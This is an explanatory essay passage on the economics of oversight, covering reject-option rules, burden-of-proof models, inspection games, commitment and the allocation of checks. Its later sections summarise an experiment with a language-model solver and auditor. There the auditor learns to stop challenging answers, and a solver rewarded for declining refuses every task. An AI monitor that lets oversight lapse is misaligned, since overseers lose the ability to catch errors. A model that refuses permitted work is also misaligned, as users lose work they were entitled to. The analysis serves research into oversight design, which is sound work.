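An overseer who is unsure can also ask someone. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, trace the formal version of this option to Chow, who in 1970 studied programs that may decline to decide. Declining carries a fixed loss, and Chow's rule is to decline whenever even the best available decision has a higher expected loss.

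Applied to a gate, this gives two lines instead of one. Suppose that asking costs A and that the reviewer always gives the right answer. The overseer should then

- allow the act if qM is less than A;
- block it if (1 − q)F is less than A;
- ask in all other cases.

If a miss costs 200, a false alarm 10 and a question 1, the overseer should allow acts with less than a 0.5 per cent chance of being harmful, block those above 90 per cent and ask about the rest. Without the option to ask, the overseer would block everything above a single line at 4.8 per cent. Asking therefore allows many harmless acts that the single line would have blocked, and stops some harmful ones that it would have allowed. If a question cost more than about 9.5, it would never be worth asking. When both errors cost 1, that limit falls to 0.5, which is why *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*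 (2020) assumes that asking costs less than 0.5.

*Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* deals with a similar choice in medicine, where a doctor may order a further test before deciding whether to treat. Approval gates on AI agents often work this way too, with a person's answer serving as the test.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer in the example wrongly approves one harmful act in five, the lower line rises only from 0.5 to about 0.6 per cent, but the upper line falls from 90 to 18 per cent. Asking about a very suspicious act is a bad idea if the reviewer may approve it anyway, so a gate with careless reviewers should block much more without asking.

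It may also be hard to compare the burden of a question with the loss from an error. Franc and colleagues consider two ways to avoid the comparison. An overseer can limit the average loss from errors among the cases it decides itself, and decide as many as possible within that limit. Or it can fix the share of cases it must decide, and minimise the average loss from errors among them. They prove that both lead to a rule of the same form as Chow's. The overseer decides the cases where the best decision has an expected loss below some threshold and passes on the rest, with a random draw for cases exactly at the threshold if necessary. A team that can review 500 cases a day should therefore get the 500 in which a decision without review would have the highest expected loss. These are not always the 500 most suspicious cases, since the overseer can block a near-certain fraud without review.

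### When people react to the line

Gates come fairly close to the assumption that behaviour is fixed. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) puts driving licences, drug approvals and merger clearances in this group, because the decision is whether to permit something in future. The right standard for these decisions depends on the harm and benefit at stake. For example, an examiner should be much surer of a driver who will carry hazardous substances than of an ordinary motorist.

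Punishment comes after the act, so it matters mainly by deterring harmful acts and chilling harmless ones. A lower standard of evidence for speeding fines deters more speeding, but it also raises the chance that a careful driver is fined by mistake, so some careful drivers may stay at home.

Kaplow, in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, models both reactions. Some people have an opportunity to commit a harmful act, and others have an opportunity to do something harmless that could be mistaken for it. The symbols are as follows:

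- b is what a person gains from the act. The densities f_H(b) and f_B(b) give how common each level of gain is for harmful and harmless (or "benign") acts.
- h is the harm that one harmful act does to others.
- γ is the number of harmless opportunities for each harmful one.
- π is the share of acts that the overseer checks, and s is the penalty.
- p_H and p_B are the chances that a person whose act is checked receives the penalty, after a harmful and a harmless act respectively.

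People go ahead if they gain more than the expected penalty. For harmful acts that penalty is b_H = πp_H s, and for harmless ones it is b_B = πp_B s. Leaving aside the cost of checking, which the standard of evidence does not affect here, social welfare is

W = ∫ (b − h) f_H(b) db + γ ∫ b f_B(b) db

where the first integral runs from b_H upwards and the second from b_B upwards.

Now let the overseer accept slightly weaker evidence, so that p_H rises by a small amount. The expected penalty for a harmful act rises by πs times that amount. This deters people in proportion to f_H(b_H), and each of them would have gained b_H and done harm h. Meanwhile p_B rises too, at a rate of p_B′ for each unit of p_H. This chills harmless acts in proportion to γ p_B′ f_B(b_B), and each of those would have been worth b_B. The factor πs appears on both sides and cancels. At the best standard the gain and the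 loss are equal:

f_H(b_H)(h − b_H) = γ p_B′ f_B(b_B) b_B

Each term has a plain meaning:

- f_H(b_H) is how many people are on the verge of committing the harmful act, and would give it up if the expected penalty rose a little.
- h − b_H is what society saves when one of them does.
- γ is how much harmless activity looks like the harmful kind.
- p_B′ is how fast mistaken penalties rise as correct ones rise. It equals 1 divided by the likelihood ratio of the borderline evidence, so it is large when that evidence is weak.
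- f_B(b_B) is how many people are on the verge of giving up a harmless act.
- b_B is what each of them loses by giving it up.

Since the right side is positive, h must be greater than b_H. Therefore, even if checking were free, the best policy would leave some acts undeterred that do more harm than good. Chilling is thus a reason for underdeterrence separate from the cost of enforcement, which was Polinsky and Shavell's reason.

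In an example from Kaplow's *Burden of Proof*, accepting weaker evidence raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110, and for a harmless act from 10 to 12. The harmful act does harm of 300, and each person deterred from it would have gained about 105, so society saves 195. Each person discouraged from a harmless act loses a benefit of about 11. Accepting weaker evidence is then worthwhile unless it discourages about 18 or more harmless acts for every harmful one it deters.

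The result can reverse when penalties are already high. If loosening raises the expected penalty from 275 to 285 for the harmful act and from 60 to 62 for the harmless one, each extra harmful act it deters saves only 20, while each harmless act it deters loses 61. Loosening must then deter about three harmful acts for each harmless one to break even.

Counting the same harm for every false alarm, as in the example of 100,000 acts, is unreliable once people react to the risk of mistaken punishment. The first people to give up a harmless act are those who lose least by it. A small risk therefore does little damage, but the damage per person grows with the risk.

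### Is "more likely than not" a good test?

Civil courts in the United States usually find against a defendant if the claim is more likely true than false. In Kaplow's model, evidence exactly at that standard satisfies

1 − F_H(b_H) = γ p_B′ [1 − F_B(b_B)]

where 1 − F_H(b_H) and 1 − F_B(b_B) are the shares of people who go ahead with harmful and harmless acts. Only γ and p_B′ also appear directly in the condition for the best standard.

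The test leaves out the harm, h, so it treats littering the same as poisoning a river. It also counts everyone who went ahead, although changing the standard affects only those who were close to deciding differently. Accepting weaker evidence will deter many firms if dumping waste is a close call, but few if nearly all of them already dispose of it properly, or if nearly all dump it and would do so under any likely penalty. We can't tell which of these is true from the ratio of guilty to innocent defendants.

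Kaplow concludes that the right standard of proof could be far above or far below 50 per cent. It should be lower when the harm is more severe or offenders are easier to deter, and higher when a lot of useful activity might be discouraged.

Earlier models seemed to support a simple answer, which is to choose the standard with the largest gap between p_H and p_B. They assumed that people choose only between committing a harmful act and doing nothing, and that the overseer may punish people by mistake for doing nothing. Under these assumptions, the only harm from a mistaken penalty is that it makes obeying the law less attractive. The two standards in the 100,000-act example are then equally good, because 90 minus 1 and 99 minus 10 are both 89 percentage points. But the looser standard exposes harmless acts to ten times the risk of a penalty, which matters a great deal if those acts are worth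 something.

The "more likely than not" test has two better defences. If the standard doesn't change how people behave, and both kinds of error are equally bad, the test produces the fewest mistakes. It also looks much easier to apply than Kaplow's condition, which depends on quantities that nobody has measured in most areas of law. Kaplow accepts that these are hard to measure, but answers that "more likely than not" needs almost the same information. To know whether a defendant is probably guilty, a court has to know how many guilty and innocent people come before it, and that depends on how people react to the standard. This is a fair reply to anyone who applies the test literally, but it is less convincing as an account of real courts, which may get by with a rough sense of whether a story is believable.

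### Stricter evidence and mistaken punishments

A stricter standard may not reduce the number of innocent people punished. It lowers the risk for each innocent person who is checked, but it also encourages more people to do the harmless act, which exposes more people to that risk.

Suppose 1,000 firms are considering a discount that is harmless but could be mistaken for an attempt to drive out a rival. The discount's value to each firm ranges from 0 to 100, with firms spread evenly across that range, and the fine is 200. The overseer checks every discount.

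| Chance of a mistaken fine | Expected fine | Firms that offer the discount | Mistaken fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80 | 200 | 80 |
| 30% | 60 | 400 | 120 |
| 20% | 40 | 600 | 120 |
| 10% | 20 | 800 | 80 |
| 5% | 10 | 900 | 45 |

Tightening the standard lowers a harmless firm's chance of being fined if it acts from 40 to 30 per cent. Mistaken fines rise from 80 to 120, because the number of harmless firms that act rises from 200 to 400. Harmless business is still better off, since 200 more firms do something useful. The number of mistaken punishments can therefore be a bad guide to how much an overseer harms innocent people, because it would be zero if everyone were too frightened to act.

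Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, shows that a stricter standard increases mistakes whenever b_B f_B(b_B) is greater than 1 − F_B(b_B). In the example, this means the expected fine has already deterred more than half of the firms. That seems unusual for everyday activities, and Kaplow allows that in a common case most people would carry on regardless, so a stricter standard would reduce mistakes as expected. How often it increases them instead is an empirical question that can't be settled from the model alone.

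The model also treats a mistaken fine as a transfer of money, with no loss to society beyond the chilling of harmless acts. Many people will think that punishing the innocent is bad in itself. Kaplow adds this harm to the model and finds that it doesn't always favour a stricter standard, because each case is less likely to end in a mistake but there may be more cases. A stricter standard also makes it harder for police and prosecutors to pursue a government's opponents, an advantage that Kaplow acknowledges but leaves out of the model.

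### What sets off a check

So far the overseer has checked a fixed share of all acts. Kaplow distinguishes three ways of enforcing a rule, and the effects of a looser standard depend on which one is used.

Kaplow uses "monitoring" to mean posting lookouts, such as a police patrol. A patrol costs about the same whether it sees one violation or five, so the standard of evidence doesn't change the cost of the patrol.

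Auditing means examining a random selection of acts, such as tax returns or restaurant kitchens. People respond to audits as they do to patrols, but the cost of auditing rises with the number of acts. If the overseer inspects one restaurant in ten, more restaurants mean more inspections. Discouraging acts, whether harmful or harmless, therefore saves audit costs. Discouraging a harmless activity can even be beneficial if the activity is worth less than it costs to inspect. For example, the owner of a tiny explosives business may be careful, yet inspections could cost more than the business is worth.

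Investigation begins only after someone notices a harmful act, such as a burglary, and tries to find out who did it. Innocent people, such as the driver of a van seen near the burgled house at night, may be accused because they resemble the culprit. Deterring burglary here protects innocent people from false accusations by the overseer as well as from burglars, because fewer burglaries lead to fewer investigations.

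A stricter standard of evidence can backfire in a second way, by increasing wrongful convictions. Suppose there are 100 burglaries a year, and investigating each one has a 2 per cent chance of convicting an innocent person. That makes two wrongful convictions a year on average. A stricter standard halves the chance to 1 per cent, but if burglaries rise to 250 because fewer burglars go to prison, the average becomes 2.5. The rise to 250 is an assumption, and with fewer than 200 burglaries the stricter standard would reduce wrongful convictions.

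Deterrence has these extra benefits under auditing and investigation, so the best policy there may deter even some acts whose gains exceed their harm, which can't happen in the monitoring model.

### More checks or weaker evidence?

An overseer who wants more deterrence can check more acts or accept weaker evidence. Suppose that it checks half of all acts and uses the strict standard from the 100,000-act example, which catches 90 per cent of the harmful acts checked and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. If every flag now leads to a penalty, a harmful act has a 45 per cent chance of one and a harmless act a 0.5 per cent chance. The overseer wants to raise the 45 per cent to 49.5 per cent, and can do it in two ways:

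| | Share of acts checked | Chance of a penalty, harmful act | Chance of a penalty, harmless act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 45% | 0.5% |
| Check more | 55% | 49.5% | 0.55% |
| Accept weaker evidence | 50% | 49.5% | 5% |

Checking more and accepting weaker evidence deter harmful acts equally well. Checking more requires a tenth more checks. Accepting weaker evidence requires no extra checks, but leaves people who do harmless things about nine times as likely to be punished. This is because more checks bring in cases of the same quality as before, whereas a looser standard adds only cases in which the evidence was previously too weak.

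Kaplow's condition for the best mix is

γ (p_B′ − p_B/p_H) f_B(b_B) b_B = 1 / (π′ p_H s)

where π′ is how much the share of acts checked rises with one more unit of spending. The bracket compares the borderline cases with the average ones. Moving between the two standards in the example, p_B′ is 1, while p_B/p_H under the strict standard is only 0.011. The left side is thus the extra chilling from using weaker evidence instead of more checks, and the right side is the money it saves, both measured for the same increase in the expected penalty on harmful acts.

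The comparison assumes that extra checks are as likely to find misconduct as the existing ones. An overseer who checks the most suspicious places first will find less misconduct in the places added later, so the advantage of checking more will shrink.

An overseer can also spare harmless acts by combining heavier penalties with a stricter standard of evidence. Suppose it uses the looser standard with a penalty of 100. If it raises the penalty to 110 and returns to the strict standard, the expected penalty for each harmful act it checks stays at 99, while the expected penalty for each harmless act falls from 10 to 1.1. In Kaplow's basic model, mistakes are therefore a reason for severe penalties, provided that the overseer also demands strong evidence. The usual objections to ruinous fines still apply, such as that people are risk-averse and may not own enough to pay.

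When penalties can't rise further, the choice between checking more and punishing on weaker evidence depends mainly on what another check costs and how valuable the harmless acts are. If checks are cheap and the acts are valuable, the overseer should check a lot and punish only on strong evidence. Punishing on weaker evidence makes more sense when each check is expensive and few useful activities resemble the harmful one.

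## What happens when the overseer cannot promise to check?

The policies described so far assume an overseer that chooses how much to check and then keeps to it. Keeping to it is hard because, if the threat of a check works, everybody behaves and each check costs money but finds nothing. The overseer then has a good reason to skip the next one, and agents who realise this have less reason to behave. Commitment is the overseer's ability to bind itself in advance to a rate of checking. Without it, misconduct can persist even where preventing it would cost almost nothing extra.

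### The inspection game

The standard model is the inspection game, in which an overseer decides whether to check an act and an agent decides whether to violate a rule, each without seeing the other's choice. Checking lowers the overseer's payoff by 2 and prevents the damage from a violation, while an unchecked violation lowers it by 100. A violator gains 1 if nobody checks and loses 9 if caught. Each cell of the table lists the overseer's payoff first, then the agent's.

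| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer checks | −2, 0 | −2, −9 |
| Overseer does not check | 0, 0 | −100, +1 |

No cell of this table is an equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices that neither side would want to change given what the other is doing. If the overseer always checks, the agent complies, but if the agent always complies, the overseer stops checking to save 2. If the overseer never checks, the agent always violates, in which case the overseer goes back to checking.

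The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, meaning that each side does one thing some of the time and the other thing the rest of the time. Let p be the chance of a check. Violating is worth, on average,

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

This is zero when p is 10 per cent. At a lower rate the agent would always violate, and at a higher rate it never would. In either case, the overseer would then change its rate.

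Let v be the chance of a violation. The overseer loses 100v on average by not checking and 2 by checking, so the two losses are equal when v is 2 per cent. If the overseer faces thousands of agents, v is 2 per cent when one in 50 of them violates, even if no agent chooses at random.

Suppose the legislature roughly doubles the penalty, so that a violator who is caught loses 19 instead of 9. Violating is now worth 1 − 20p, which is zero when p is 5 per cent. The overseer's payoffs haven't changed, so v is still 2 per cent.

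| | Violator loses 9 if caught | Violator loses 19 if caught |
|---|---|---|
| Acts checked | 10% | 5% |
| Acts that are violations | 2% | 2% |
| Acts that are uncaught violations | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Overseer's average cost per act | 2 | 2 |

The harsher penalty halves the checking but leaves the violation rate unchanged, a result game theorists call the paradox of penalties. With fewer checks, slightly more harm gets through, which cancels out what the overseer saves. The violation rate stays the same because it equals the cost of a check divided by the damage a check averts, and the penalty affects neither. Halving the cost of a check to 1 would halve the violation rate.

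The paradox applies only if the penalty is large enough to make an agent comply when a check is certain. If an agent gained from violating even when caught, it would always violate and the overseer would always check. Raising the penalty enough to outweigh that gain would greatly reduce violations.

### Robinson Crusoe and the police

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, used this result to attack the economic theory of crime, including the work of Becker and Stigler. A driver in a hurry can't treat the chance of being caught as fixed, the way someone without an umbrella can treat the chance of rain, because the police respond to how people drive. Tsebelis calls the mistake of treating a responsive opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who believes he is alone until he finds a footprint.

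Rewards for good behaviour fail for the same reason as penalties. If welfare programmes made crime less attractive, the police would enforce the law less until crime returned to its old level. Tsebelis extends the argument to regulated industries, economic sanctions and managers. A manager who raises bonuses and penalties can check on staff less often, but they will behave no better. Anyone who wants fewer violations should instead change the monitor's payoffs.

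As evidence, Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found the research too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime. The review gives the argument little support, because failing to establish an effect doesn't show that there is none. Tsebelis (1990) still titled a later version of the argument *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*.

Tullock (1995), in *Further Comments on Penalty and Crime*, objected that the argument assumes the police are unsupervised, when in fact they are supervised. Supervision matters a lot in the example, because if a legislature holds checks at 10 per cent while the violator's loss rises to 19, violating is worth 1 − 2 = −1 on average, and violations stop.

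According to *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), the result is misleading for tax evasion because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. The payoffs can be linked if the overseer keeps the fine, because a higher fine then also makes checking more rewarding. If the overseer in the example collected whatever the violator lost, raising the fine from 9 to 19 would reduce the violation rate slightly, from 2/109 (1.83 per cent) to 2/119 (1.68 per cent).

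Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reached the original conclusion again in two richer models. In one, each side is unsure of the other's payoffs, and in the other, the players have more than two options. With these models, Tsebelis answers the complaint that a two-by-two table is too simple, but the police in them still adjust to the penalty, which is the step Tullock disputes.

Tsebelis also accepts that a higher penalty may reduce violations at first, until the police notice and cut back on enforcement. The theory doesn't predict how long this takes. If it took ten years, a legislature might reasonably consider the higher penalty a success.

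### What people do in the laboratory

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, introduced an experiment to test these predictions. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, analysed 5,880 decisions by 196 people in Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. The other half were inspectors, who could pay 5 points to check one person and received 10 if that person had stolen.

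Everybody played 15 rounds with a mild punishment of 6 points and 15 with a harsh one of 25. One group began with the mild punishment and the other with the harsh one, so practice or boredom could not explain the results. In equilibrium, the harsher punishment should reduce inspections from 83 to 20 per cent and leave theft at 50 per cent.

Harsher punishment reduced inspections, but by much less than predicted. It had a stronger effect on theft, which also fell. Under mild punishment, inspectors checked too rarely and people stole more than half the time. Under harsh punishment, inspectors checked too often and people stole less than half the time.

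Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are limited in how well they reason about one another. But the thieves' behaviour seems fairly sensible, because under harsh punishment stealing loses money on average whenever inspectors check more than 20 per cent of the time, which they did. The inspectors departed further from the theory, by adjusting too little.

*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) examines the matching prediction for inspectors, that paying them more should reduce crime without increasing inspections. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) summarises this and similar laboratory work as showing that higher punishment reduces inspection, while offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. The paradox therefore looks half right, since overseers do inspect less when penalties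 rise, but this offsets only part of the deterrent effect. However, these experiments are short games among strangers, and a professional inspectorate with years of data might adjust more fully.

### Announcing the rate in advance

Suppose the overseer announces that it will check a random 10.1 per cent of acts, and agents believe it. Violating is worth 1 − 1.01 = −0.01 on average, so agents comply.

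| | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Acts checked | 10% | 10.1% |
| Acts that are violations | 2% | 0 |
| Spending on checks, per act | 0.2 | 0.202 |
| Damage, per act | 1.8 | 0 |
| Overseer's total cost, per act | 2 | 0.202 |
| Agent's average payoff | 0 | 0 |

An overseer that can commit to checking makes almost the same number of checks as one that cannot, but its costs are nine tenths lower. Without commitment, some misconduct has to remain, because the overseer checks only if there is enough misconduct to make checking worthwhile, whereas a committed overseer checks even when there is not.

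This arrangement is called inspector leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (Von Stengel, 2016) traces it to a 1966 paper by Maschler. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the wider field, which began with arms control and now includes accounting and environmental surveillance. It finds that leadership applies naturally to inspections. Only the inspector can lead this way, because a party with a legal duty to comply can't openly announce how often it plans to cheat.

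At exactly 10 per cent, the agent would be indifferent between complying and violating. Maschler assumed that an indifferent agent would choose what suits the inspector. Von Stengel justifies this better by noting that the inspector could always raise the rate slightly, which would make compliance strictly better for the agent. In practice, an overseer would want a larger margin than 0.1 of a percentage point.

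Tsebelis considered a version in which the police act as leader and claimed that the original equilibrium survives. He argued that if the police checked more than the equilibrium rate, the public would stop violating and the police would then want to check less. This is true of police who can change their minds, but a leader in Maschler's sense has given up that option. The same point helps to explain the disagreement with Becker. Becker's state also chooses, in its case the probability of conviction, but unlike Tsebelis's police, it chooses first and keeps to its choice.

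If the overseer can commit to a checking rate, heavier penalties become useful again. When a violator who is caught loses 19, checking just over 5 per cent of acts is enough to deter violations, and the overseer's cost falls to about 0.1.

The 2 per cent of violations in the original equilibrium is therefore inefficient, unlike the misconduct that remains when a committed overseer finds that preventing more would not be worthwhile. Removing it makes the overseer much better off and leaves the agent no worse off. The violation rate alone is not enough to tell which kind of violation remains. *Inspector Leadership*, a text on verification, states that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. Leadership predicts this, but 98 per cent compliance without commitment would also fit the description.

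### Making the promise believable

An overseer who successfully commits to checking can look wasteful because its checks deter violations and so find none. Suppose there are 10,000 acts a year. The committed overseer makes 1,010 checks, spends 2,020 and catches nobody. The uncommitted overseer makes 1,000 checks, spends 2,000 and catches 20 violators, averting damage of 2,000. Its checks seem worthwhile because the damage they avert equals the spending, but it misses another 180 violations, which do damage of 18,000. A manager who judged checks by the violations they caught would wrongly cut the committed overseer's programme.

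Random selection helps if outsiders can verify it. Von Stengel describes an inspector who uses a roulette wheel, or some other device with a known probability, to decide whether to inspect. The inspector then has no discretion to skip a check that the device selects. An arms treaty could go further by specifying the frequency of inspections and a public random draw. Von Stengel's longer games also show a limit of such promises. Once the inspector has used up a fixed number of inspections, the inspected party violates whenever it can, so the timing of checks matters too.

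Reputation can replace a formal device if agents notice when the overseer stops checking. In the example, an overseer that secretly skips its checks saves 0.2 per act. If agents find out and never trust it again, its cost rises from 0.2 to 2 on every later act, so cheating would leave it much worse off. But a single agent will struggle to notice. Even when the overseer checks one act in ten, an honest agent has a 12 per cent chance of going 20 acts without a check. Agents therefore need published figures or a way to compare how often each of them is checked.

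An overseer can also allow for some distrust by promising a higher rate of checking. Suppose it announces a rate of 20 per cent, and agents think there is a 60 per cent chance that this is true and a 40 per cent chance that it isn't checking at all. They expect a rate of 12 per cent, which is enough to deter them. If the overseer keeps its promise, its checks cost 0.4 per act, a fifth of its cost without commitment.

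### Who checks the checkers?

Another solution is to have someone with different incentives do the checking. In their survey of the economics, Agarwal and colleagues describe work showing that a separately rewarded supervisor can restore commitment when the overseer can't commit to checking. However, the supervisor may collude with the people being supervised.

Paying an inspector a bonus for each violation caught can reduce violations but cannot eliminate them. Suppose each check costs the inspector 2, and the inspector suffers none of the damage from violations. With a bonus of 100 per catch, checking is worthwhile for the inspector only if at least 2 per cent of acts are violations. With a bonus of 200, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. No bonus brings it to zero, because an inspector paid only for catches earns nothing when everybody behaves.

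Bonuses can also reward the wrong thing. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice* identifies conditions under which changing police incentives raises the clearance rate, the share of crimes that police count as solved, while crime and false accusations also increase. A government watching only the clearance rate would think its policy had worked.

Paying the inspector for each check, rather than for each unsafe act caught, avoids this. At 2.1 per check, the inspector is willing to examine acts that are almost certainly harmless, and checking 10.1 per cent of acts costs the overseer about 0.21 per act. But the inspector now has a reason to report checks that never took place.

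In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), the economist David Rahman proposes occasionally testing the inspector with deliberate violations. Suppose the overseer plants a fake violation in one of every 20 acts it assigns to the inspector, and deducts 50 from the inspector's pay for each one the inspector misses. Skipping a check saves the inspector 2 but costs 2.5 on average, so the inspector checks. The planted violations give the inspector something to find, as real ones did in the original equilibrium.

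Planting fake violations works only if the inspector can't tell them from real ones. It also does little against bribery unless the overseer plants fake bribes too, because an agent who offers a bribe reveals that the violation is real. Becker and Stigler suggested paying enforcers enough that collusion isn't worth the risk. The overseer must keep planting violations even when inspectors never miss any, so the commitment problem returns at a higher level. The sums are smaller, though, because in this example the overseer plants fakes in only about one act in 200.

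### Training a solver and an auditor

A computer program that checks a random tenth of acts keeps checking even when it finds nothing, although its owner may switch it off. But if the monitor is an AI model that learns from rewards, training may teach it to stop checking. Agarwal and colleagues studied this with two language models, a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides whether to challenge the answers. The principal, here the person overseeing the training, sets both models' rewards. Saying that a model has an "incentive" to do something means only that training makes that behaviour more likely, and the model doesn't have to reason about rewards.

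In the basic version of their game, the equilibrium is:

share of answers that are aligned = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

share of answers audited = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

An aligned answer is one that does what the principal wants. The symbols are as follows:

- r_catch is the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer.
- r_audit is the cost of an audit.
- r_fp is the auditor's extra penalty for challenging a good answer.
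- Ω is what the solver gains from a bad answer, such as the approval that a persuasive guess might win.
- r_A is the solver's reward when an audit finds nothing wrong or there is no audit.
- r_M is the solver's reward, usually negative, when an audit exposes a bad answer.

The earlier example is the special case in which r_catch is 100, r_audit is 2, r_fp is 0, Ω is 1 and r_A − r_M is 10, which gives 98 per cent aligned answers and a 10 per cent audit rate. Penalising the solver more heavily reduces auditing but leaves the share of bad answers unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues present this as the known paradox of penalties.

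They give two reasons to keep changing the rewards during training. First, models that learn by small steps may circle a mixed equilibrium without settling there. Second, the principal would prefer good answers with no audits, but no fixed rewards can sustain that outcome as long as Ω is positive. Because the models adapt gradually, a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards might hold the models near that outcome. This differs from commitment because the principal steers both sides instead of binding itself to an audit rate.

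In the experiment, copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model for programming, acted as solver and auditor. The solver wrote a Python program or declined. The auditor then wrote one test to expose a bug, or declined. After each block of training, the controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently worked well while still trying the others. On the principal's own scale, a correct program that the auditor left alone scored 1, a bug the auditor caught scored 0.5, declining scored 0.1, a false alarm scored −0.3 and a bug that nobody caught scored −1.

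The researchers compared this with three baselines. "Solver-only" trained only the solver, with a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise. "Fixed-binary" trained both models with unchanging rewards of 0 or 1. "Fixed-default" trained both with the same one of the controller's eight sets of rewards throughout. The hallucination rate is the share of all the solver's responses, including refusals, in which it submitted a wrong program.

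| Training method | Hallucinations on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed-default | 59.8% |
| Fixed-binary | 60.8% |
| Solver-only | 62.2% |

The paper reports the drop from 59.8 to 28.6 per cent as a 52 per cent reduction. On 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the rate was 84 per cent with fixed-binary and 56.75 per cent with changing rewards, a 32 per cent reduction.

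Much of the improvement came from declining to answer. When forced to attempt every LiveCodeBench task, the trained solver failed 85 per cent of them, about the same as the model before training. It chose well when to decline, since it failed 99 per cent of the tasks it would have refused. But it solved fewer LiveCodeBench tasks overall than the fixed-binary model, and it scored worse on the principal's own scale than fixed-binary, solver-only and the untrained model. Fixed-binary and solver-only also gave no reward for declining, so the solver had no reason to decline rather than guess. Rewarding the solver for declining can easily make it decline too often. A solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for declining refused all 400 tasks.

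It is also unclear how much the controller's choices contributed. The controller used each of the eight reward sets between 8 and 11 times in 80 rounds, and its final estimates of their value were nearly equal. Choosing among them at random might have worked as well. Each method had only one main training run, so luck could account for some of the differences between methods.

Midway through training, the auditor in the fixed-default run declined to challenge 99.7 per cent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, which left the auditor too little reason to keep checking. If they are right, the inspection game's problem appeared in a trained model. But the solver still got about 60 per cent of held-out tasks wrong, so the auditor had many errors left to find. It lost 2 points for an invalid test and gained only 1 for catching an error, so an auditor that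 was bad at writing tests may have learned that it was safer not to challenge.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose, but did not test, a training scheme closer to Maschler's roulette wheel. A more reliable judge, such as a human, reviews every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. Neither model is told which unflagged answers the judge will see, and both can be penalised if the judge finds a bug in one of them. This resembles Rahman's planted violations, except that the auditor is secretly tested on the solver's real mistakes. An auditor that flags nothing can no longer reduce the chance of review to zero, but the random share must then be large enough to deter by itself. With the payoffs in the example and a judge who is always right, that share would have to exceed 10 per cent.

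## How should a limited number of checks be spread?

Many overseers cannot afford the rate of checking they would otherwise commit to, because a legislature or head office fixes their budget. They have to decide whom to check, which reports to verify and when to visit. Spreading the checks evenly can fail to deter anybody, even though it looks fair.

*The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (Lando and Shavell, 2002) describes taxpayers who can each gain $100 from a false deduction and face a $1,000 penalty if an audit exposes it. The tax office has enough staff to audit 6 per cent of returns. If it picks them at random, the expected penalty is $60 and everybody cheats. If it instead announces that it will audit 12 per cent of the half of taxpayers whose surnames begin with A to M, and nobody else, that half expects a penalty of $120 and stops cheating. Everyone from N to Z still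 cheats, so the same number of audits halves the cheating.

Any rate above 10 per cent is enough to deter, so the office could do slightly better still by checking at just over that rate and covering almost 60 per cent of taxpayers. Lando and Shavell's general rule is to find the rate at which each check does the most good, apply it to as many people as the budget allows and leave the rest unchecked. An overseer with enough checks to apply that rate to everyone should check everybody to some extent, though not always at the same rate.

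### When concentration helps

Whether concentrating checks on one group deters more people than spreading them evenly depends on how much people gain from the offence. Suppose the penalty is $1,000 and the overseer can check either 5 per cent of everyone or 10 per cent of one half of the population.

| Gain from offending | Share offending if the overseer checks 5% of everyone | Share offending if it checks 10% of one half |
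|---|---|---|
| $90 each | 100% | 50% |
| Spread evenly from $0 to $100 | 50% | 50% |
| $40 each | 0 | 50% |

Concentrating checks helps in the top row because an even spread deters nobody. It does harm in the bottom row because a 5 per cent rate is already enough to deter everyone. An overseer therefore needs some idea of what rate deters people before it abandons an even spread.

The overseer never needs more than two rates. Suppose it checks some people at 0, some at 10 and some at 20 per cent. Two people at 10 per cent require as many checks as one at 0 and one at 20. If the pair at 0 and 20 offends less on average than the pair at 10, the overseer should move people from the middle group to the outer groups in equal numbers until the middle is empty. If the pair at 0 and 20 offends more, it should move equal numbers from the outer groups into the middle until one outer group is empty.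 Either change removes a rate without requiring more checks or increasing offences.

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) reaches similar conclusions for police who want to minimise crime. In a random crackdown, police announce that they will monitor one group more heavily, even though its members are no more likely to offend than anyone else. The paper's example is the Belgian province of East Flanders, where police with two radar machines announced which stretch of highway they would monitor during which six hours. On the two main highways, drivers on an announced stretch had a 20 to 24 per cent chance of passing a working radar, compared with less than 2 per cent otherwise. Announcements lowered the share of speeding drivers by 2 to 19 per cent, depending on the road and the statistical model.

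In 2002 the police could issue more than twice as many tickets as in 2000. They carried out five times as many announced controls, but a driver's chance of meeting a radar during one stayed about the same. This matches the theory, in which extra money enlarges the closely watched group and leaves both monitoring rates unchanged. It doesn't show that an even spread would have worked less well. That depends on how drivers respond to a rate between the two, which nobody could observe because the police used only two rates.

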